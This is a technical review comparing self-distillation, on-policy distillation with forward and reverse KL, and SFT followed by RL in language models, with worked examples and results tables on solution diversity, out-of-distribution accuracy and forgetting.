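J(π) = average over d of KL(π‖π₀(·|d)) + β KL(π‖π₀)

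The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second keeps it near the starting model. The derivation depends on how much the demonstrations raise the probability of each solution:

I(y) = average over d of log [π₀(y|d) / π₀(y)]

The logarithm is called the pointwise conditional mutual information between y and d. It is positive if the demonstration makes y more likely and negative if it makes y less likely. Collecting terms gives

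J(π) = (1 + β) Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(I(y)/(1 + β)))]

This has the same form as the RL objective, so the same argument gives the optimum:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(I(y)/(1 + β)) / Z

Here Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. For two correct solutions A and B,

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp((I(A) − I(B))/(1 + β))

The RL formula uses the difference in rewards in place of I(A) − I(B). When both solutions are correct, the reward difference is zero, but I(A) − I(B) need not be.

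The effect can be large. The earlier model uses strategy A on 30% of attempts and B on 20%, and fails on the rest. Its correct rollouts, which serve as the demonstrations, are therefore 60% A and 40% B. If each demonstration multiplies the odds of its own strategy over the other by 32, then I(A) − I(B) is (0.6 − 0.4) × log 32, or 0.69, and with β at zero the ideal ratio of A to B doubles from 3:2 to 3:1. If each round's model supplies both the teacher and the demonstrations for the next, training to the optimum gives 17:1 after the second round and about 370:1 after the third.

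The theorem does not establish that demonstrations favour the common strategy. B would gain if demonstrations of B made the teacher favour B, while demonstrations of A only helped it avoid errors. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that common solutions usually receive more support, because demonstrations tend to resemble them and the teacher shares the student's preferences. The theorem also assumes that the teacher stays fixed at the starting model. In their experiments the teacher follows the student, which could make the effect compound, as in the example.

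In their toy problem, two regions earned equal reward. GRPO with a KL penalty kept both, but self-distillation collapsed to the region that the starting distribution slightly favoured. This happened at every value of β they tried, although the formula implies that a large enough β would restore the original ratio. They built the teacher by multiplying the student's probabilities by a bell curve centred on a correct sample, so the toy problem shows what happens if a teacher prefers solutions close to its demonstration, but not that language models have this preference.

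### Finding routes through graphs

In the main experiment, the model reads a list of nodes and connections and must write a path from the start to a target, such as a node named "triangle". Several chains of nodes lead away from the start. Each chain contains one category, such as birds, fruits or fish, and ends at a shape. Two of the end points have the target's name and the other two are distractors, so each graph has more than one correct path. Some of the training paths to the target have 11 nodes and others have 15, which encourages the model to rely on the short ones.

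Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,000 graphs, with four rollouts per graph, a KL penalty and three random seeds for every method. They tested GRPO, self-distillation, and GRPO with a diversity reward. This gives a rollout extra reward for each of the other three rollouts that shares no categories with it.

| Test graphs | Paths to the target | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 11 or 15 nodes | Good pass@1, but pass@k rose slowly |
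| Larger | 20 nodes | Highest pass@1 of the three methods, but pass@k rose slowly |
| Some paths cut | 11 nodes, with a connection missing on the way to one of the two targets | Almost no successes at any k |

GRPO's accuracy rose much more steeply with repeated attempts. On the cut graphs, GRPO with the diversity reward did better than ordinary GRPO. The models ranked in the same order on path variety. Across 64 rollouts per graph, self-distilled models used the fewest categories of path, GRPO models used somewhat more, and adding the diversity reward to GRPO raised the number substantially. Models of other sizes showed a similar pattern.

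This is strong evidence that a model can have higher average accuracy and still do worse when some solutions stop working. Path length does not explain the failure, because the paths that remained on the cut graphs were no longer than the short training paths. The choice of OOD test also matters, since self-distillation would appear to generalise best if we looked only at pass@1 on the larger graphs.

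It is less certain that the models failed because they had lost the other paths. A cut graph also requires a model to detect that a connection is missing, and the self-distilled models may have stopped checking for this. The larger graphs don't test this possibility, because their paths have no gaps. A control test that cut only the paths the model rarely used would help separate the two explanations. The category count supports the lost-paths explanation, but it includes failed attempts, so a model that followed the wrong chains would also look more varied.

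### Science questions and conflicting replications

Nicolicioiu and colleagues then trained two larger models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, using SDPO's published configuration. They also tried a version with three teachers, each given a different correct demonstration. The table gives averages over the four subjects and three seeds.

| | Qwen3-8B: pass@1 | Qwen3-8B: pass@16 | Olmo-3-7B: pass@1 | Olmo-3-7B: pass@16 |
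|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 75.3% |

For Qwen3-8B, the difference in pass@1 between GRPO and ordinary self-distillation is smaller than the variation between seeds, but the difference in pass@16 is several times larger. Olmo shows a clear trade-off on average. The one exception is materials science, where self-distillation had the higher pass@16 (84.1% against 79.6%).

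*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, describes the Qwen3-8B figures as a rise in pass@1 and a fall in pass@16. But the figures compare self-distillation with GRPO, not with the model before training. On coverage, they show only that self-distillation ended lower than GRPO, which doesn't establish that it reduced the model's initial coverage.

Guessing could also produce much of the gap. In biology, Olmo's pass@16 was 80.9% after GRPO and 56.4% after self-distillation, although its pass@1 was about the same (50.2% and 53.4%). A model would get almost exactly GRPO's results (50.3% at pass@1 and 80.6% at pass@16) if it always answered 40% of four-option questions correctly, guessed blindly on 41% and always got the rest wrong. Nothing shows that the GRPO model guessed this way, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

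*DemoPSD* (2026) found the opposite on science questions from the same benchmark. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SDPO and GRPO in the same code and sampled 16 answers per question. SDPO had higher average accuracy (63.4% against 60.5%) and was more likely to produce at least one correct answer (79.3% against 75.4%). It led on the second measure in all four subjects. The paper proposes a rival to SDPO, so there was no obvious incentive to make SDPO look good. However, the GRPO baseline may have been weak, since its average accuracy in biology was only 33.5%. Self-distillation therefore does not consistently give lower coverage than GRPO on these questions.

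*Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives some support to the original finding. In its tests of Qwen3-4B on the same four sciences and tool use, SDPO's answers to the same question generally shared more wording with one another than GRPO's did, especially in biology. Shared wording is only weak evidence of a shared strategy.

### Why varied demonstrations did not help

If self-distillation narrows a model because most of its demonstrations show the common strategy, varied demonstrations should prevent the narrowing. With equal numbers of A and B demonstrations, each favouring its own strategy equally, I(A) − I(B) is zero and the model keeps its original ratio of A to B.

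Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on the graph task. They collected correct paths from models trained with GRPO and the diversity reward, and used them to make sets of demonstrations that differed in variety. Students trained with these sets did well on familiar graphs, but they used few categories and had low pass@8 on the cut graphs, however varied the demonstrations were. The frequency of each strategy among the demonstrations therefore can't be the whole explanation. The teacher may favour familiar paths even after seeing an unfamiliar one, so that demonstrating an unfamiliar strategy reinforces it less than demonstrating a familiar one would.

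Teachers' probabilities depend on which valid solution they are given. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) kept the problem and the student's text fixed and replaced one valid reference solution with another, which changed the teacher's probabilities substantially. This supports the theory's premise but does not show which solutions become more likely.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects how often the student uses each strategy. Suppose 90% of demonstrations show strategy A and the rest show B, and the teacher follows the demonstration it is given with 99% probability, otherwise using the other strategy. Minimising the average KL(student‖teacher) exaggerates the imbalance, and the student uses A 97.5% of the time. If training instead minimises the average KL(teacher‖student), the student uses A 89.2% of the time, which roughly preserves A's share of the demonstrations.

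Zucchet and Linderman (2026) tested this choice in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* by training Olmo 3 7B Instruct on the chemistry questions. Token entropy collapsed with KL(student‖teacher) but stayed stable with SDPO's default, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a compromise between the two orders of KL. Entropy also collapsed when the teacher was always identical to the current student, but not when the teacher followed the student slowly. Accuracy differed by only a few percentage points among settings that avoided collapse. Each setting had a single training run.

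The theorem uses KL(student‖teacher), so it does not exactly describe training with SDPO's default divergence. That default may also explain why the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models on science questions, despite their lower pass@16. On the graph task, self-distillation had the lowest entropy. But GRPO had similar entropy there with and without the diversity reward, although it used many more categories with the reward. Zucchet and Linderman did not count strategies or measure pass@k, so it is unknown whether a different divergence would preserve alternative solutions.

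### Loss of doubt and checking

A self-distilled model can also fail on new problems because it no longer checks its own reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this in mathematics. They first gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 hard problems, with and without a full correct solution in the prompt. Without the solution, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 expressions of doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the solution, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such expressions. A student trained to imitate a teacher that has seen the solution can therefore learn to express little doubt, even though it must solve new problems without the solution.

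To measure the effect on accuracy, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers of each kind.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SFT on answers written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| SFT on answers written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

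The same model wrote all the training answers, and all of them were correct, so the large drop in the last row came from how the answers reached the solution. The amount of training text may also have contributed, because answers averaged about 12,000 tokens in one set and 2,000 in the other.

SDPO had a similar effect when the researchers trained the same model on about 14,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. GRPO raised accuracy slightly on both, from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC. SDPO reduced accuracy less when the researchers removed the long reasoning from the teacher's demonstration and left only the final written solution.

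Kim and colleagues tested whether suppressing doubt causes some of the damage by running GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. The penalty may also have disrupted training in other ways, but this experiment is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation between fewer such words and lower scores.

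The researchers attribute SDPO's better results in science to the narrow range of questions. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test uses the same types, so a model can learn a short routine for each. To test the effect of range, they trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers. But its scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 were lower when it trained on fewer problems, and even with the full training set they stayed below the starting model's. GRPO improved as the number of problems grew.

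*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that giving the teacher more of the solution made tokens where a model expresses uncertainty or changes direction rarer in models trained for long reasoning, but had little effect on instruction-tuned ones. *DemoPSD* also found that SDPO's accuracy on harder science questions peaked early and then declined, even though it stayed more accurate than GRPO on the familiar questions.

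These findings offer another reason for the failure on cut graphs. A model that rarely reconsiders may follow its first path past a missing connection, even if it could have found the other path. Losing the habit of checking and losing a strategy both reduce OOD accuracy, but they need different remedies. Kim and colleagues measured average accuracy and expressions of doubt, so their experiments do not show whether the models also lost strategies.

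### Self-distillation compared with supervised fine-tuning

Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not test SFT, so their graph task results do not give a ranking of all the methods. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) compared self-distillation with SFT, using expert demonstrations instead of the student's own correct rollouts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. Self-distillation gave higher pass@k than both SFT and the starting model at every k up to 128, so it does not always reduce coverage.

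Several differences could explain why their result looks more favourable. The expert demonstrations may have contained knowledge the model lacked, and in practice the researchers used KL(teacher‖student), the order that better preserves a mixture of strategies. They also had no GRPO model for comparison, and self-distillation could raise coverage above the starting model's but still leave it below GRPO's.

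Self-distillation also seems to preserve unrelated abilities better than SFT. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that SFT substantially lowered scores on six tests of earlier abilities, while self-distillation caused little loss. Hübotter and colleagues found smaller differences after training Qwen3-8B on programming. Its average on four tests outside programming was 43.5 before training, 42.4 after SDPO, 41.8 after GRPO and 41.4 after SFT on the teacher's correct answers. The order may change over longer training, since Robert and Qader cite an experiment on a sequence of tasks in which self-distillation caused more forgetting than RL. None of these tests removed a model's usual way of solving a problem, so they can't show how SFT would have compared with self-distillation on the cut graphs.

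## Distillation from a stronger teacher

A self-distilled model learns from a teacher that has the same preferences, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that this can leave the model with only one of several equally good solutions. A separate, stronger teacher can expose a student to strategies it has never used. Whether the student learns them depends on which model generates the training text and on the order of the two models in the KL divergence.

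### Text source and KL direction

At each position in a text, let T(v) be the teacher's probability for the next token v, and S(v) the student's. Training can minimise either of two divergences:

forward KL = KL(T‖S) = Σ T(v) log [T(v) / S(v)]

reverse KL = KL(S‖T) = Σ S(v) log [S(v) / T(v)]

As the earlier comparison showed, forward KL penalises a student much more heavily than reverse KL does for dropping one of its teacher's strategies. SFT on a teacher's solutions uses forward KL on text written by the teacher, while on-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL on text written by the student. Song and Zheng point out that the choice of divergence is separate from the choice of text. If training compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, either divergence can be used with either kind of text.

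The choice of divergence matters most when a student is too small to copy its teacher perfectly. Suppose a teacher solves a problem with strategy A on 59% of attempts and strategy B on 40%, and on the other 1% mixes up the two and gets a wrong answer. A small student can specialise in A, or it can use both and often mix them up.

| | A | B | Confused | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
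| Teacher | 59% | 40% | 1% | | |
| Specialised student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Student with both strategies | 42% | 28% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The student with both strategies has the lower forward KL, and the specialised student has the lower reverse KL. The specialised student is also more accurate, at 99% against 70%. But on new problems where only strategy B works, it would succeed on about 1% of attempts, compared with 28% for the other student.

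Reverse KL can also neglect a strategy that the student is able to learn. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive how strongly each divergence changes a token's logit, the score that determines its probability. The upward push is

forward KL: T(v) − S(v)

reverse KL: S(v) × [log (T(v) / S(v)) + KL(S‖T)]

Suppose one token decides between two solution methods, A and B, and the teacher chooses B 40% of the time but the student only 0.1%. The gradient towards B, measured on B's logit, is 0.399 with forward KL and 0.0065 with reverse KL, which is about 60 times smaller. If the student also generates the training text, it almost never produces a solution that uses B, so it gets almost no feedback on how to carry B out.

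Measurements of token entropy fit this account. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had high entropy, but only 6.8% of the student's did after distillation with reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman show that this narrowing weakens, and can reverse, as the teacher's distribution becomes flatter, although they saw no average rise in entropy in their language models. Neither result shows how many strategies a student kept.

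### Separating text source, KL direction and learning rate

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar tested every combination of text source and KL direction at two learning rates, and ran each combination with three random seeds. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models, each trained for one task, into a 1-billion-parameter model. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown puzzles. In Countdown, the model combines three numbers to reach a target. The table gives accuracy on the medical questions.

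| Divergence and text source | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, teacher's text | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| Forward KL, student's text | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Reverse KL, teacher's text | 5.7% | 46.0% |
| Reverse KL, student's text | 69.3% | 59.3% |

Averaged over the three tasks, the best result was 72% with student text and 73% with teacher text. Forward KL averaged 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Reverse KL mainly corrects tokens to which the student gives high probability and the teacher gives low probability, so it depends more on training text that contains the student's own mistakes.

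Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. On seven tests of other abilities, the average score changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The source of the training text made much less difference, which complicates the earlier evidence that training on a model's own text preserves its old abilities. The findings may still be compatible, because Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's predictions, and a higher learning rate tends to move them farther.

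KL direction mattered more for coverage. On new three-number puzzles, students trained on their own text had similar pass@1 with forward and reverse KL, but clearly higher pass@10 with forward KL. This is what we would expect from the two-strategy example, although Piskorz and colleagues did not count strategies.

On harder puzzles with four numbers, students trained on their own text had 10–15% higher pass@k than students trained on the teacher's text, with both divergences. The three-number method still works on these puzzles but requires a longer search, so the result shows that the students used a familiar method better rather than that they retained an alternative one.

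This advantage did not reliably last through later RL. Piskorz and colleagues trained the distilled students with RL for 300 steps on four-number puzzles. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly, but their rewards later collapsed. Students distilled on teacher text, with either forward KL at the lower rate or reverse KL at the higher rate, started near 0% but achieved the best final results.

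In another experiment, the researchers told a teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into a student that normally reasoned in English. The student largely kept to English when it trained on its own text with reverse KL, but switched almost completely to Spanish under the other combinations of training text and objective. When the student had begun an answer in English, the teacher probably continued in English too, so the student could match it without learning to answer in Spanish. This helps when the teacher's habit is unwanted, but it could also stop a student from learning a new strategy.

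These results come from students with at most 1.5 billion parameters and mostly from short answers, with teacher responses averaging 94 to 135 tokens. In a mathematics test where teacher responses averaged 622 tokens, training on student-generated text with reverse KL gave the best score, but each setting was run only once.

Other studies disagree about which divergence works better on student text. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), training a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics collapsed under forward KL and was most stable under reverse KL. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026), forward KL performed better, and entropy fell almost to zero under reverse KL. One possible reason for the disagreement is that forward KL can make a student's text almost random early in training. Piskorz and colleagues observed this phase, but their students recovered, which may be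 harder when solutions are long.

### Merging specialists in 2026 models

Many developers now use on-policy distillation to merge specialist models into one, as in the MiMo-V2-Flash recipe. The student generates its own answers, and the specialist model for the relevant area, such as mathematics or tool use, scores each token.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this method entirely replaced the stage in which DeepSeek had trained one model on several areas with RL. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), V4 had more than ten teachers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) had over 40. Other developers report two teachers in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), five in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), seven in *Motif 3* (2026) and twelve in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA organised much of its post-training around the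 method in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used it for Super but not Lightning. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, also lists the latest GPT models among those trained with the method, but cites no OpenAI document for this.

Some developers choose reverse KL because it concentrates a student on fewer outputs. The Solar developers want the student to focus on continuations in which the teacher is confident, and the KAT-Coder developers expect this to reduce interference between areas. However, a student may drop strategies its teachers use less often. Students can also lose abilities that no specialist covers. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA counters this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as an additional teacher.

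### What several teachers add up to

Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, work out the ideal result when several teachers give feedback on the same problem. If teacher i has weight wᵢ and writes solution y with probability pᵢ(y), the student's ideal distribution is

forward KL: π\*(y) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(y)

reverse KL: π\*(y) = Π pᵢ(y)^wᵢ / Z

Π denotes a product, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Forward KL therefore gives a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities, while reverse KL gives a geometric mean, which is low if any teacher's probability is very low.

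Suppose two teachers have equal weight. One uses strategies A and B equally often, and the other uses B only once in a thousand attempts. The ideal student uses B on 25% of attempts with forward KL but only 3% with reverse KL. With reverse KL, one teacher that rarely uses a strategy can therefore nearly eliminate it from the student, even if another teacher uses it often.

The geometric mean also has advantages. Di and colleagues consider two teachers, one of them an expert with 90% of the weight, and a question with ten possible answers, one of them correct. If the expert gives the correct answer 99% of the time and the other teacher gives every answer equal probability, the student is correct 98% of the time with reverse KL and 90% with forward KL. They suggest this is one reason on-policy distillation often causes less forgetting than SFT. But if the second teacher is misleading and gives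 the correct answer a probability of only 10⁻³⁰, the student's accuracy falls to about 6% with reverse KL, but only to 89% with forward KL.

Reverse KL can also favour a bad first step in a long solution. In another example, the expert chooses the correct first token 99% of the time and then usually writes the same continuation. After the wrong first token, it spreads its probability evenly over many continuations. The second teacher again guesses evenly and has 10% of the weight. Geometric averaging gives extra weight to probability spread over many continuations, so the student's chance of starting correctly falls to 85% for 40-token solutions. For solutions of 68 tokens or more, the student is more likely to start wrongly than correctly.

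The theory describes the optimum of each objective, which a real network may not reach. It also always pairs teacher text with forward KL and student text with reverse KL, so it can't separate the effect of the text's source from that of the KL direction, as Piskorz and colleagues did. In several of the 2026 models, only one specialist scores each answer, so teachers may rarely conflict on the same problem. Di and colleagues suggest that the starting model can still act as a second teacher, because training begins from its preferences.

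### Students of RL-trained teachers on new problems

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested whether students learn their teachers' ability to generalise. They used GRPO to train three specialists, each on a different set of mathematics problems, from Qwen3-8B, which had already been through general post-training. They then distilled the specialists, separately and in combination, into new copies of Qwen3-8B, using a reverse KL loss on text the students generated. For comparison, they trained other copies with RL on the combined problem sets.

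Students that each learned from a single specialist reached 97.1% of their teachers' average score on familiar tests. The table shows how average scores on three harder competition tests changed from the starting model's.

| Training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| RL on one problem set (the teachers) | −11.4 |
| Distillation from one RL-trained teacher | −8.6 |
| RL on combined problem sets | −15.7 |
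| Distillation from several RL-trained teachers | −11.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B, a stronger general model | −3.0 |

Distilled students thus generalised better than their RL-trained teachers but worse than the model they started from. This loss of generalisation persisted when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which generally did better than the starting model, so a weak teacher does not fully explain it.

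The way Wang and colleagues chose the tests weakens this comparison. They counted a test as in-distribution only if all three RL-trained teachers kept more than 97% of the starting model's score. This guaranteed that at least one teacher had lost 3% or more of that score on each of the harder tests, so the students' smaller losses may partly reflect the selection. Wang and colleagues also didn't repeat the training runs with different seeds.

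In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues defined the distribution shift in advance. They pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used RL on problems with 11 to 14 to produce a teacher. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, a distilled student gained 93–96% of the teacher's improvement. The teacher also generalised to problems with 15 to 17 operations, but the student gained only 76–86% of that improvement.

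The researchers also tested combinations of skills, using stronger outside models as teachers. One student model learned programming and the use of long documents separately, and improved at both. But on programming questions about long documents, it scored 44%, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. RL on both skills raised the score to 46%. On software repair, which combines programming and tool use, distillation raised the score from 6.6% to 8.1%, while RL raised it to 7.8%. The teacher scored 9.8%.

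RL did better than distillation in a simple arithmetic task with two new operations, A and B. Models were trained on each operation, alone and repeated, but never on A followed by B or the reverse. Over five seeds, RL on both operations gave average accuracies of 93% and 90% on the two unseen orders. Distillation from RL-trained specialists gave 78% and 74% with reverse KL, and almost the same with forward KL. The specialists scored 1–2%, so the student combined the operations far better than either of its teachers.

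Broader training data removed the drop in competition-test scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the grade-school problems with a more varied set and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student scored higher than the starting model on all five mathematics tests. The added problems may have made the harder tests less novel to the student. These tests involve harder problems or new combinations of skills, so a lower score doesn't show that a student lost an alternative strategy.

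### A case where on-policy training generalised better

In *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) found a clearer advantage for on-policy training. They used a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1-billion-parameter reranker, a model that orders search results by relevance. In their best method, the student produces several rankings, the teacher's relevance scores determine each ranking's reward, and GRPO makes the better rankings more likely. The table uses nDCG@6, which is 1 when the top six results are in the ideal order.

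| Training | Familiar searches | 11 new search tasks | All 126 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.697 | 0.712 | not reported |
| Matching the teacher on fixed examples | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.656 |
| Matching the teacher on the student's rankings | 0.748 | 0.739 | 0.666 |
| Teacher-based reward on the student's rankings | 0.762 | 0.767 | 0.681 |

The first and last distillation methods in the table scored almost the same on familiar searches, but the reward-based method led by 4.6 points on the 11 new tasks and by 2.4 points across all 126 tasks. The student also outscored its teacher on the 11 new tasks. The teacher scored 0.688, which was lower than the student's score before distillation.

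Training on the student's own rankings did not produce this gain by itself. Ordinary on-policy matching scored 0.739 on the 11 tasks, slightly below the 0.742 of a method that used fixed examples. But with a teacher-based reward, switching from the teacher's rankings to the student's raised the score from 0.736 to 0.767. The study supports combining on-policy training with rewards, which is closer to RL than to the token-by-token distillation in the 2026 models. Most comparisons used one random seed, and ranking a short list of documents is very different from writing a long solution.

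## What happens when supervised fine-tuning is followed by reinforcement learning

Most released models go through SFT before RL, so either stage could make them lose alternative solutions. RL also depends on SFT, because it can reinforce only what the SFT model writes. To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers have tested models at many points during training. In these experiments, SFT usually causes the larger losses. RL repairs some of them if SFT has not gone on too long and the resulting model writes something useful to reinforce.

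### An early peak during supervised fine-tuning

Chu and colleagues, whose paper gave rise to the slogan "SFT memorises, RL generalises", compared the two methods from a single SFT checkpoint. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison but tested the models throughout SFT. They used the same 11-billion-parameter Llama model as Chu and colleagues, and also Qwen2.5-7B. Their tasks were the card game GeneralPoints, the navigation task and a matrix task in which the model is trained to find ranks and tested on finding determinants.

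On all three tasks, an earlier SFT checkpoint had higher OOD accuracy than the one RL started from. In GeneralPoints, Llama's accuracy with changed card values peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and Qwen's at checkpoint 120 of 800. In one run, accuracy under the changed rule fell from 16.2% to 4.7% between checkpoints 100 and 1,200, while accuracy under the training rule rose from 24.8% to 76.1%. The usual check for overfitting doesn't detect this decline, because the loss on new hands under the training rule keeps falling.

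Much of the rise before the peak came from learning the answer format. At checkpoint 10 of another run, about 80% of the model's steps had an invalid format, and it solved no hands under the changed rule. By checkpoint 50, format errors had almost disappeared and accuracy was 12.4%, about 70% of its 17.5% peak. At its peak, then, the model can use the required format but does not yet strongly associate the face cards with their old values.

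Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, found a similar peak on less artificial problems. They trained more than 100 models, each joining a small Qwen3 or Gemma 4 language model to a network that processes biological data.

| Data | Task | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | Explain how a genetic variant leads to a disease | Molecular networks absent from training |
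| RNA | Choose the best drug target from five genes | Hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer absent from training |
| Proteins | Predict what a protein does | Two species absent from training |

On the DNA task, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on familiar networks rose from about 68% after one pass through the data to about 90% after 16 passes. Its accuracy on new networks peaked at about 73% after two to four passes, then fell to about 68% after 32. On the RNA task, out-of-distribution accuracy fell by as much as about 18 points from its peak. On the protein task, out-of-distribution scores also peaked before in-distribution scores, although that result comes from a single random seed.

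Repeating examples seems to do more harm than the amount of training. When Fesser and colleagues used each protein example only once and increased the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000, the smaller model's OOD score doubled from 0.11 to 0.22 (1 would be perfect). The gains shrank as the data grew, but the score did not fall.

Ren and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they used SFT on mathematics. Accuracy on other tasks fell during the first pass through the data, largely because replies became too long, and recovered over the next several passes. The model could already do those tasks before training, and its training data contained thousands of different mathematics problems, whereas every GeneralPoints example used the same rule. Stopping SFT early is therefore not a safe general rule, because it would have helped in GeneralPoints but left Ren and colleagues' model at its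 lowest accuracy on other tasks.

### How much accuracy RL restores

Jin and colleagues also started separate RL runs from many of the SFT checkpoints. The table shows their average results for Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on GeneralPoints hands under the changed rule.

| SFT checkpoints where RL began | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 | 18.2% | 15.7% |
| 400 to 1,100 | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| 1,200 to 1,600 | 15.1% | 9.6% |

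RL raised accuracy when it started from any of the eight middle SFT checkpoints and lowered it when it started from any of the other eight. The best score after RL was 19.7%, the same as the best score during SFT. This is why Jin and colleagues describe RL as restoring a lost ability rather than adding a new one.

The test has only 234 hands, so the individual scores have standard errors of about 1.7 to 2.6 points. Even so, chance would rarely produce three such unbroken blocks. However, eight of the sixteen published scores under the training rule after RL are exactly 1.025 times the score before RL, and they do not correspond to a whole number of hands. These eight scores are probably not direct measurements, which is a reason for caution about the rest of the data.

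Jin and colleagues argue that recovery is limited because RL needs a mix of successes and failures to learn from. With PPO, Llama recovered only from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, where it solved roughly 40% to 80% of familiar hands. Their Qwen results do not fit this explanation. RL helped at several checkpoints where Qwen solved only 32% to 35% of familiar hands, and did harm at late checkpoints where it solved 61% to 68%. Late SFT must therefore damage something other than the success rate. It may reduce the variety of the model's attempts, which would be consistent with the finding in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that SFT checkpoints with higher pass@1 tended to reach a lower peak pass@10 after RL.

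*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports the same early peak and partial recovery, with some loss of in-distribution accuracy. However, parts of its analysis match that of Jin and colleagues almost word for word, so it does not settle the matter independently.

Jin and colleagues ran a broader experiment and got different results about what RL restores. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on Open-R1, a public collection of reasoning solutions, then trained them on mathematics with DAPO and tested them on six benchmarks outside mathematics.

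| | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, average of six tests | 46.4% | 42.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of six tests | 55.3% | 51.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-following | 61.4% | 52.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, avoiding common misconceptions | 67.0% | 59.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | 27.7% | 26.4% | 32.1% |

The paper labels the first column the OOD peak, but its scores match those the paper gives elsewhere for the models before any SFT, so the average never rose above its starting level during SFT in this experiment. RL brought the larger model's average almost back to that level but recovered almost none of the lost instruction-following. The score on graduate-level questions rose above its original level, which offset much of that loss in the average.

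Skipping SFT did not solve the problem in this set-up. After 400 steps of GRPO applied directly to Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on another set of graduate-level science questions fell from 33.9% to 15.2%, and a safety score fell from 74.5% to 6.5%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so many answers were probably marked wrong because of their format. Hou and colleagues also applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B but found a ten-point improvement outside mathematics, so the collapse is not typical of RL without SFT.

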